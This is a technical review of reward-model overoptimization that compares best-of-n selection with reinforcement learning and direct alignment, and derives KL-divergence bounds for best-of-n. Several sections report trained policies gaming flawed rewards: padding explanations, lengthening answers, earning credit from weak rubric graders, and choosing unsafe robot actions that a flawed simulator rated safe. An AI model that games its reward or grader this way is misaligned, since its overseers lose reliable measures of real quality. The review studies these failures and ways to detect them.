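Neither method benefits more throughout. The curves also can't be compared reliably, because the team calculated KL divergence from n for best-of-n but estimated it for PPO as half the average squared log ratio of new to old probability. That estimate is accurate only near the base policy. For example, if every answer the trained policy gave were e¹⁰ times as likely as before, the true divergence would be 10 nats, but the estimate would be 50.

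Best-of-n and PPO failed in different ways. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-n with a single reward model returned one sentence that named the right airport but then digressed to flights from San Francisco. The PPO policy also named the right airport, but repeatedly called it a "major hub" through the rest of a long paragraph. It had apparently learned that length earns reward regardless of content.

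The ensembles' answers to this prompt read better but were not reliable, so a higher score from the gold model does not guarantee factual accuracy. The PPO policy trained with the variance penalty placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, although the airport is a short drive to the south.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries and of chatbot answers, and on a third data set that labels whether one text follows from another, which they used to reward factual summaries. To see why reward models disagree, they pretrained the same language model five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models. They then compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose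 members shared a run and differed only in fine-tuning, much as in the work of Coste and colleagues. They used a larger reward model as the gold reward and prompted a language model, PaLM 2, for a second evaluation.

Ensembles improved best-of-n, and those from different pretraining runs helped most. In the summarization task with the largest proxies, the selected summary beat an unselected one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from several. But the largest n was 64, which is only 3.2 nats from the base policy. Reinforcement learning went much further, and the gold reward fell in some runs even as the training objective improved. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles from one pretraining run, and with the more diverse ensembles only when their members were the smallest size. Ensembles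 improved both methods, but the study tested them under much more optimization in reinforcement learning, so it can't show that best-of-n is inherently easier to protect.

Some errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was human preference. When the reward was factual consistency, they got shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is hard to contradict. Disagreement between members can reveal an error only if they extrapolate differently, and far from the training data they may all extrapolate the same way.

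The gold model was trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies, so it could share their mistakes. The reinforcement learning runs showed more overoptimization when scored by PaLM 2, which had not seen those comparisons. This supports the suspicion raised in the 2022 paper that a gold model closely related to the proxy underestimates overoptimization. It may also help explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, since in their experiment the gold model had labelled the proxies' training data and its scores were correct by definition.

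### What the KL penalty added

In the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty raised gold reward no more than stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL distance. Neither ensemble study contradicts this. Coste and colleagues compared the gold reward of policies after a fixed number of training steps, and a penalty would do well in that comparison even if it only kept the policy from moving past the point where gold reward peaks. The poor result for a single reward model with a coefficient of 0.2 suggests that the penalty can also stop the policy before it reaches that point.

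Still, a penalty that replaces early stopping is useful to a developer who has no gold curve to show when to stop. When Coste's team extended their PPO runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and the small penalty, the gold reward of the ensemble policies stayed near its best level.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty strength until it had roughly converged. They objected to taking rewards from successive points in a single run, as Coste and colleagues had done, because a policy partway through training may earn less reward than another policy at the same KL divergence. In their results, the gold reward fell when the penalty was weak, and a better ensemble raised it at a given KL divergence. They call the penalty and the ensemble complementary, since the penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct errors in the reward model. They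 did not compare penalized and unpenalized policies at the same KL divergence, as a retest of the 2022 finding would require.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proposes a warning signal for best-of-n that needs less compute. The method trains a small second network on ordinary answers from the base policy to predict the reward model's activations at one layer from the text. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and poorly for strange ones. Its squared error, which the paper calls caution, becomes a penalty on the reward model's score, and best-of-n picks the answer with the highest penalized score.

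The base policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the gold reward was whether the answer was correct. The second network learned only from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The team then tested it on other GSM8K problems, on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all n and then the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent:

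| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak and cut the loss after it from 7.7 points to 1.5. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. The extreme case was BigBench-Hard, where selecting the best of 512 answers with the reward model alone almost always returned a wrong one.

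The choice of what to predict mattered more than the strength of the penalty. On a scale from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (caution alone), strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 both gave at least 80% accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512, while 0.2 gave 72.5%. When the team replaced the reward model's activations with those of a random network as the prediction target, accuracy at the same n never exceeded 75%.

Part of the gain may come simply from favoring answers that follow the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That solution also ignored the instruction to give the final number in a set format. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first. Following the format evidently makes an answer more familiar, which helps on arithmetic tests, but elsewhere the penalty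 might lower the rank of an excellent answer that is unusual.

Yu and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalized score. Their result may not hold for reinforcement learning, because a policy could also learn during training to exploit the second network's errors, whereas best-of-n selection picks samples that benefit from those errors only by chance.

### Direct alignment without a separate reward model

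Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula for the tilted policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The result depends only on the probabilities of the two answers under the new and old policies. The developer can therefore adjust the policy until its implied rewards fit people's choices, without generating new answers during training.

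In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for Goodhart curves in DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven values of β. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak regularization, the best policy often appeared after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

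The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d = √KL, fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the 2022 formula for best-of-n, fitted them about as well as the logarithmic formula. These results confirm that √KL is a good horizontal axis, but they give no reason to prefer the logarithm, so they don't support the idea that trained policies follow a different law from best-of-n.

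Model size mattered more than it had in 2022. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest model held up better and hardly declined under IPO. Gao and colleagues had seen almost no effect from enlarging the policy, but a clear one from enlarging the reward model. The two results are compatible because in direct alignment the same network is both the policy and the reward model.

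The decline needs a somewhat different explanation because no reward model scores unfamiliar text during this kind of training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the loss, which depends only on the two answers in each comparison and leaves the probabilities of all other answers largely unconstrained. Correcting for DPO's known length bias did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

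### Held-out accuracy is a poor guide

The 2022 experiment gave weak evidence that a reward model's error on held-out comparisons determines how well it withstands optimization. Most later results suggest it does not. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which is not the similarly titled paper by Kim's team, found clearly different best-of-n curves for proxies of similar accuracy. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and the one with the highest held-out error was among those that did not overoptimize. Eisenstein's team trained 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy, but two from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. In direct alignment, too, accuracy on comparisons was unrelated to win rate among models of the same size.

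This is partly due to the choice of test comparisons. Kim and colleagues examined the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, which pairs correct solutions by people with wrong ones by GPT-4. The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could often tell the two apart without judging the mathematics. Scores on this test explained only 3% of the variation in γ for one of the two base policies. Scores on a test with three correct and three wrong solutions per problem, drawn from many models, explained 94%.

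A test that predicts failure under best-of-n may not be the best one for choosing a reward model for PPO. One test design explained close to 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results. Another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim's team attributes such gaps to choices that affect a PPO run but don't arise in best-of-n, such as the training algorithm and its hyperparameters.

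## Comparisons judged by people or by exact checks

A larger reward model that serves as the gold reward may share the proxy's mistakes. Human judges and exact checks avoid this problem, but human judges are expensive and exact checks exist only for some tasks. Few experiments that use either one have optimized the same proxy with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

### Summaries and web answers

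Stiennon and colleagues had people judge summaries produced by both methods. They trained PPO policies with different KL penalties, and they also selected summaries by best-of-n, using as the proxy either their reward models or ROUGE, an older automatic score based on word overlap with a human-written summary. The rate at which people preferred the selected summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. How far one can safely push best-of-n therefore depends heavily on the proxy.

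These results can't be compared cleanly with PPO because the PPO curve came from an earlier version of the reward model, while the best-of-n curves came from the final reward models and an earlier small one trained on about three quarters as much data.

The same work shows that a score can stop predicting human preferences on the outputs of trained policies. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised baseline, but in only about 50%, no better than guessing, when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback. The reward models still matched labelers' preferences 62% of the time on such summaries.

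*WebGPT* compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for both. The base policy was a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, trained to browse the web on about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team improved its answers either by PPO with a KL penalty or by generating 64 answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answer to the base policy's answer 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the PPO policy's answer. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone.

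Best-of-64 had an advantage unrelated to the reward model's errors. Each of the 64 attempts browsed the web separately, so the method could visit many more websites and then keep the answer with the best material. OpenAI later named this as a possible reason for best-of-64's lead. The paper also suggests that PPO's need for tuning may have contributed, and that the reward model may have been more reliable on best-of-n's answers than on PPO's because most of its training data came from the base policy and best-of-n.

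The team also closed much of the gap they had first seen between the base policy and PPO by tuning the base policy's training length and sampling temperature. Some of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning had come from a poorly tuned base policy.

For larger experiments, the team replaced people with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. They found that it predicted human preference well when they were not using reinforcement learning. Later experiments that use a model as the gold reward may therefore underestimate the damage from reinforcement learning more than the damage from best-of-n.

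Best-of-64 is only 3.2 nats from the base policy. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality fell. *WebGPT* thus compares a moderate amount of selection with one trained policy, and can't show how either method behaves past its peak.

### Best-of-16 against a trained image model

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, made a more detailed comparison using text-to-image models. The base policy was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained policy was a public version of the same model optimized by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm related to PPO that compares the rewards of several outputs for the same prompt. The proxy reward was GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. Training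 had raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95.

The comparison used 398 new prompts, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". For each prompt, an automatic picker chose one of 16 images from the base model, which was then compared with a single image from the trained model. The main picker was an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It estimated the probability that an image matched its prompt. An image counted as correct only if it passed two further automatic checks, one by another vision-language model and the other based on an object detector.

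Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote down the plan for the main test, including the picker, n = 16 and the rule for counting an image as correct. Best-of-16 raised accuracy from 41.2% to 58.8%, but a single image from the trained model was correct 68.0% of the time. The trained model's lead over best-of-16 was 9.3 points before rounding, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 12.8.

The two judges disagreed about this result. The trained model scored 9.6 points higher than best-of-16 under the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points lower under the vision-language judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore asked people to judge one image from each method for every prompt, without telling them which model had produced it. Their judgments put the trained model 5.5 points ahead. A second human check, planned before its images were sampled, put it 6.5 points ahead.

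Compared with the human labels, the two automatic judges were biased in opposite directions. The detector judge favored the trained model, passing 89.7% of its correct images but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 images. Most of this difference came from prompts with colors, where the judge used the same color classifier as the GenEval reward. Replacing the classifier reduced the bias but did not remove it. The vision-language judge favored best-of-16, passing 34.7% of the wrong best-of-16 images but only 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. The picker was also a vision-language model and had chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the faults that remained tended to be ones that such models miss. An automatic gold reward can therefore favor reinforcement learning if it resembles the training reward, or best-of-n if it resembles the picker.

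### Where the gap came from

Almost the whole gap came from 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. The table gives the human-judged accuracy of the selected base image minus that of one image from the trained model, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the trained model did better.

| Picker | n | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
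|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, first check | 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, second check | 16 | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter model | 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two automatic judges | 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| A person | 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

On position prompts, the base model seldom drew the objects in the right arrangement. For 38 of the 79 prompts, people found no correct image among its first eight, so no method of choosing among them could have succeeded. On the other prompts, a single image from the trained model was correct 76% of the time, about as often as the base model's first three images included a correct one. The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the rest because a person looked through the base images until one passed, whereas the trained model was judged on a single image per prompt.

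On prompts that asked for exact numbers of two kinds of object, people put best-of-16 ahead of the trained model by 18.3 points in both checks. The model's training prompts had asked for the number of only one kind of object, which may explain its weakness, though Bhatnagar did not test this. A trained model has to generalize from its training prompts, while best-of-n can apply its picker to each new prompt.

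Some prompts were impractical to solve with best-of-n. With up to 128 attempts each, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model did not. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Best-of-16 used 16.4 times as much compute per prompt as generating one image with the trained model. At that rate, the compute saved by using the trained model offsets each 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

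### When both methods used the same proxy

The main picker differed from the reward used to train the model, so the results so far compare two practical ways of getting a correct image, not two ways of optimizing one proxy. Two smaller experiments in the same paper used the same proxy for both methods.

In the first, the GenEval reward itself picked among the base images. It can't recognize the objects in some prompts, so this comparison covers the 258 prompts with objects that it knows. These are the shares of correct images according to the two automatic judges:

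| Method | Correct images |
|---|---|
| One base image | 27.2% |
| Best-of-16, GenEval reward as picker | 43.2% |
| Best-of-16, vision-language model as picker | 46.0% |
| Best-of-16, perfect picker | 67.0% |
| One image from the trained model | 54.6% |

With the same proxy, reinforcement learning was 11.4 points ahead of best-of-16, and best-of-n did not catch up by n = 32. Selecting by the reward missed many correct images among the samples, since a perfect picker would have reached 67.0%. Sixty of the 258 prompts specified a position, and no picker did well on those.

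The trained model's true lead may be smaller than the 11.4 points measured by the automatic judges. One person checked the GenEval reward's picks on 80 prompts with known objects and judged 63.8% correct. In a separate check of all 258 prompts, people judged 69.0% of the trained model's images correct. These figures suggest a smaller lead, but they are not a proper comparison because the prompts and labelers differed.

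The second experiment used 200 prompts that asked for an image containing a given text. The proxy was a program that reads the text in an image and compares it with the requested text. A vision-language model judged whether the images were correct, but in a sample checked by hand, 19% of the images it passed were wrong. By its judgments, a single image was correct 32.8% of the time from the base model and 57.5% of the time from a model trained on the proxy reward. Best-of-n selection from the base model, using the same reward, matched the trained model at about 5.6 samples. The contrast with the first experiment suggests that the relative value of best-of-n and reinforcement learning depends on how well the proxy ranks the base model's outputs.

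Neither experiment traces a Goodhart curve for reinforcement learning, because Bhatnagar used finished public models and could not vary the amount of training. The best-of-n curves showed little overoptimization in the tested range. With the vision-language picker, accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at n = 32. On the 140 prompts with objects that GenEval does not cover, accuracy peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at n = 32.

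The paper also includes a public model trained on GenEval without a KL penalty. It was correct on 58.1% of prompts, compared with 68.5% for the main trained model on the same random seeds, and best-of-16 matched it. This result differs from the 2022 finding that a penalty brought no benefit beyond early stopping. But the two models may differ in training length and other settings, and nobody compared them at the same KL divergence.

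Bhatnagar also checked whether the trained model behaved like a tilted policy. If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor on every prompt. The average factor was about six, which would raise accuracy on a prompt from 10% to 40%, or from 50% to 86%. The actual changes varied far more between prompts than chance would explain, and they were larger where the base model was weak. Applying a single factor to every prompt predicted 61.5% accuracy for the trained model, below the 68.0% observed. The training reward was graded rather than pass/fail, so there was little reason to expect an exact match.

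### Reinforcement learning against weak graders

The remaining studies each used only one method. They can show how optimizing a flawed reward goes wrong, but not whether the other method would have failed sooner, later or less badly against the same reward. Comparing a reinforcement learning result from one study with a best-of-n result from another doesn't solve this, because the studies differ in their tasks, base policies, proxies and amounts of optimization.

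In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A grader model, either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B), decided which criteria an answer met. The gold reward came from a panel of three frontier models, not from human judgment or an exact check. Members of the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

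With the weak grader, the proxy reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong grader, HealthBench scores were still rising at the end of training.

To see what the policy was learning, the team looked at criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. Under the weak grader, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, did not state the required claim, or was only on topic. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors,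 of the same kinds and in similar proportions.

The weak-grader experiment on medical questions gave similar results for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This fits the 2022 result that a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner.

A better grader can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Even when the policy was trained with the strong grader, models that judged answers by the rubric preferred it to the base policy, but models that judged overall quality without the rubric preferred the base policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

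Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for stopping training that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Under the weak grader, the proxy reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not signal that training should stop earlier.

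### Reinforcement learning with an exact answer key

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward of every answer. The model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain, which gives 124,416 possible cases. The program finds every smallest set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features. The true reward is high if an explanation names the relevant features and no others.

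The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against deliberately flawed versions of this reward. One version, the sufficiency reward, checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. A model can satisfy it by naming nearly every feature. In one late example, the model named eight features when three determined the decision. The sufficiency reward ended at 0.940 on held-out cases, while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

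Before training, the team also tested how often each flawed reward ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting each tie as half an error. The table compares this error rate with the true reward after training. All runs started with a true reward of 0.731, and cells with two numbers show two separate runs.

| Reward used for training | Pairs ranked wrongly | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
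| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, with 5% random errors in reading features | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact, with 30% random errors | 30.8% | 0.641 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Correct decision only | 50.4% | 0.714 |

The last row shows why the damage doesn't depend on ranking errors alone. Almost every explanation stated the correct decision, so nearly all received the full reward. The training algorithm learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and 137 of the 150 steps had none. The policy therefore changed little, even though the reward did not separate good explanations from bad ones.

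A reward can also be useful when its absolute scores are wrong. When the team removed a rule from the reward program's copy of the access policy, the final proxy scores in two runs were only 0.619 and 0.458. True reward still rose to 0.875 and 0.840, because the faulty program ranked most explanations in the right order.

The sufficiency reward also did harm in a second implementation, but less. In the original runs, policies trained on it ended 0.218 below those trained on the exact reward. In ten replication runs, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether differences in model set-up and numerical precision explained the discrepancy, but none of them did.

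They also point out that ranking errors drive best-of-n selection, though they did not test it. Best-of-n would probably respond differently to at least some of these rewards. With the sufficiency reward, it could only choose padded explanations that the base policy already wrote, whereas training raised the average number of features named from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other.

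### Best-of-n for robot actions

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested only best-of-n in their paper on reward hacking in robot control. Their policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each decision, it proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The simulated robot then carried out the first steps of the highest-scoring sequence.

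The team introduced errors only into the simulator used for prediction. They either added noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects or made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. An unaltered simulator supplied the gold reward, so the team could measure the exact error in the proxy reward for each selected action.

Across all 60 test cases, increasing n from 1 to 75 in best-of-n selection raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed simulators, compared with 49.8% with a perfect one. Safe completion declined in some groups of tasks, which the team selected because they showed this effect. In one group involving simulated human hands, it fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. In a task of handing over a soda can, it fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75, though with only ten attempts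 at each n.

A test that held the situations and candidates fixed provides more direct evidence. The team first discarded every action that the flawed simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the highest-scoring action among the rest. The number of decisions in which the chosen action was still unsafe rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. With more candidates, the procedure more often chose unsafe actions that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe, and no rule based only on those predictions could have filtered them out.

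Soft best-of-n, which is more likely to pick higher-scoring candidates but does not always pick the top one, helped somewhat. At n = 75, its better settings raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the predicted arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. With noisy positions, the gain was only about one point. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having a simulator.

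Robot control also weakens the usual assumption that best-of-n stays close to the base policy. A single choice among 75 candidates diverges from the base policy by at most about 3.3 nats. But an episode can contain 40 such choices, and their divergences add up, so the full sequence of actions can diverge by as much as 130 nats.

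## How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Most researchers in the experiments above calculated the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n instead of measuring it. The formula is convenient because it doesn't require the model's probabilities. However, it is exact only under a condition that language models don't meet, and any error is an overestimate.

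### From ranks to a divergence

An answer's rank quantile, u, is the share of the base policy's answers to the same prompt that have a lower proxy reward. An answer with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. Assume for now that scores never tie and that each individual answer has negligible probability. Then the u of a single answer drawn from the base policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

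Best-of-n returns the highest-ranked of n draws. That draw ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. The density of the returned answer's rank is the derivative of u^n, which is n·u^(n−1). The base policy's density is 1 everywhere, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·u^(n−1).

With n = 4, the highest-scoring answers become four times as likely, a median answer half as likely, and an answer at the 10th percentile 250 times less likely. An answer at about the 63rd percentile stays as likely as before. No answer can become more than n times as likely as it was, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

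The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor, taken over the answers that best-of-n returns:

KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du, for u from 0 to 1.

The logarithm splits into ln n + (n − 1) ln u, which gives two integrals:

KL = ln n · ∫ n·u^(n−1) du + (n − 1) · ∫ n·u^(n−1) ln u du.

The first integral is 1, because it adds up a whole probability distribution. The second has the antiderivative u^n ln u − u^n/n, which is −1/n at u = 1 and zero at u = 0. So

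KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

OpenAI explains the result by comparing best-of-n to sampling only from the top 1/n of the distribution. Drawing until an answer from the top 1/n turned up would give a divergence of exactly ln n. For large n, best-of-n is less strict because all n draws miss the top 1/n about 37% of the time, and its divergence is almost one nat lower.

| n | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Median rank of the returned answer |
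|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | top 16% |
| 16 | 1.84 | top 4% |
| 64 | 3.17 | top 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | top 0.07% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | top 0.001% |

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues used the formula as an equality in 2020, and many later papers did the same. OpenAI's post gave the formula on the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has a probability above zero. Language models don't meet this condition, because text is discrete and every answer a model can write has a probability above zero. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues disproved the equality in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) and showed that the formula is an upper bound for every prompt and every n.

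An answer with base probability p covers an interval of ranks of width p. If the interval runs from a to b, best-of-n returns the answer with probability b^n − a^n. The derivation above gives the top of the interval a larger factor than the bottom, but both ends represent the same answer. The answer's actual factor is the average over the interval, and this averaging can only reduce the divergence from the base model. In the career example from the first section, which has three possible answers, the exact divergence of best-of-64 is 2.60 nats, while the formula gives 3.17.

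Beirami and colleagues use an example with only two outputs, each with a base probability of one half. The better output has reward 1 and the worse one reward 0. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if every draw produces it, which has probability 1/2^n. The exact divergence is therefore

KL = ln 2 − h(1/2^n),

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. As n grows, h(1/2^n) goes to zero, and the divergence approaches ln 2 without ever exceeding it.

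| n | Worse output returned | Exact KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 64 | almost never | 0.69 | 3.17 |
| 60,000 | almost never | 0.69 | 10.0 |

By n = 8 the policy has almost nowhere left to go, but the formula keeps rising with ln n.

### When the formula is accurate

The formula's error depends on how often an answer repeats among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws coincide, which is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If no answer has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1.

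Long answers often satisfy this condition. Suppose the most likely answer to a prompt has 100 tokens, with a geometric mean probability of 0.7 per token. Its total probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the error is negligible even at n = 60,000. If the mean is 0.9 instead, the answer's probability is about 1 in 38,000. The error is then at most 0.2 nats at n = 64, but at n = 1,000 the bound rises to 53 nats, which is too large to be useful.

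For large n, the formula's error depends on the base probability ε of the highest-scoring answer. Once n is well above 1/ε, best-of-n returns that answer almost every time, and the true divergence levels off at ln(1/ε). The formula's value keeps rising, so its error grows without limit, roughly as ln(nε). For an answer with a base probability of 1%, the true divergence levels off at 4.6 nats, and the formula exceeds that value from about n = 270.

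The true divergence can also rise in steps. In one of the paper's constructed cases, the best of five outputs has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the second-best output nearly always, until n is large enough that the samples are likely to include the best one. The true divergence is 1.4 nats at n = 100 and 1.8 at n = 1,000, while the formula gives 3.6 and 5.9. As n increases further, the true divergence rises towards 9.2 nats.

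### An estimate from the chosen answer

Calculating the exact divergence would require the scores and probabilities of all possible answers. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only ε, now standing for the base probability of the answer that best-of-n actually returned, which the language model can supply:

estimate = (1 − ε)^n · [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) · ln[(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε].

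The weight (1 − ε)^n is the probability that none of n fresh draws would produce this answer. If the answer is very rare, the weight is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the old formula. If the answer is common, the weight is close to 0 and the estimate is close to ln(1/ε). For n = 64 and a chosen answer with a base probability of 10%, the estimate is 2.29 nats, compared with 3.17 from the old formula.

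The developer averages the estimate over many selections. The estimate can never exceed the old formula's value, and Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but they found no counterexample in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. The estimate can vary a lot between selections when a rare, high-scoring answer appears in some batches but not others.

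They also tested the estimator on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For prompts with little variety in their answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was well off even at about n = 20, and the estimator was considerably more accurate. The team picked these prompts by hand, and the rewards were the answer's probability under the base policy and its shortness. Both rewards favor answers that the model is likely to repeat, which are unfavorable conditions for the formula, so the examples don't show how large its error is with an ordinary reward model.

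### How often best-of-n wins

The same reasoning about ranks gives the win rate, how often the proxy scores a best-of-n answer above a single answer from the base policy. If we draw n + 1 answers and set one aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-n picks from the other n, so it wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64.

When answers can repeat, this too becomes an upper bound, because a tie counts as half a win. In the two-output example, the win rate levels off at 75%. The error is much smaller than for KL divergence. It is at most (n − 1)δ/2, and for large n it approaches half the base probability of the best answer. If that probability is 1%, the win rate levels off at 99.5% instead of 100%. The proxy decides which answer wins, so the win rate does not measure gold reward.

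### Ties, continuous outputs and other divergences

Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite number of outputs and no tied scores. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, removed both assumptions. The proof starts with n random numbers from a standard exponential distribution. The divergence between the distribution of the largest number and that of a single one is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. The proof then converts the numbers into rewards and the rewards into answers. Applying the same conversion to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them (the data processing inequality), so the formula is an upper bound on the divergence between best-of-n and the base model.

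The bound is exact if the outputs are continuous, no two outputs have the same reward, and the rewards have a continuous distribution without gaps. A model that generates images or movements can come close to meeting these conditions, but a language model can't.

Ties matter in practice because many automatic checks only pass or fail an answer. Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers pass, and best-of-64 returns a random passing answer if there is one. The divergence is then 2.29 nats, and it cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, however large n is, even if the base policy never writes the same answer twice. The condition that n²δ be small applies only when scores don't tie, so it can't be used here.

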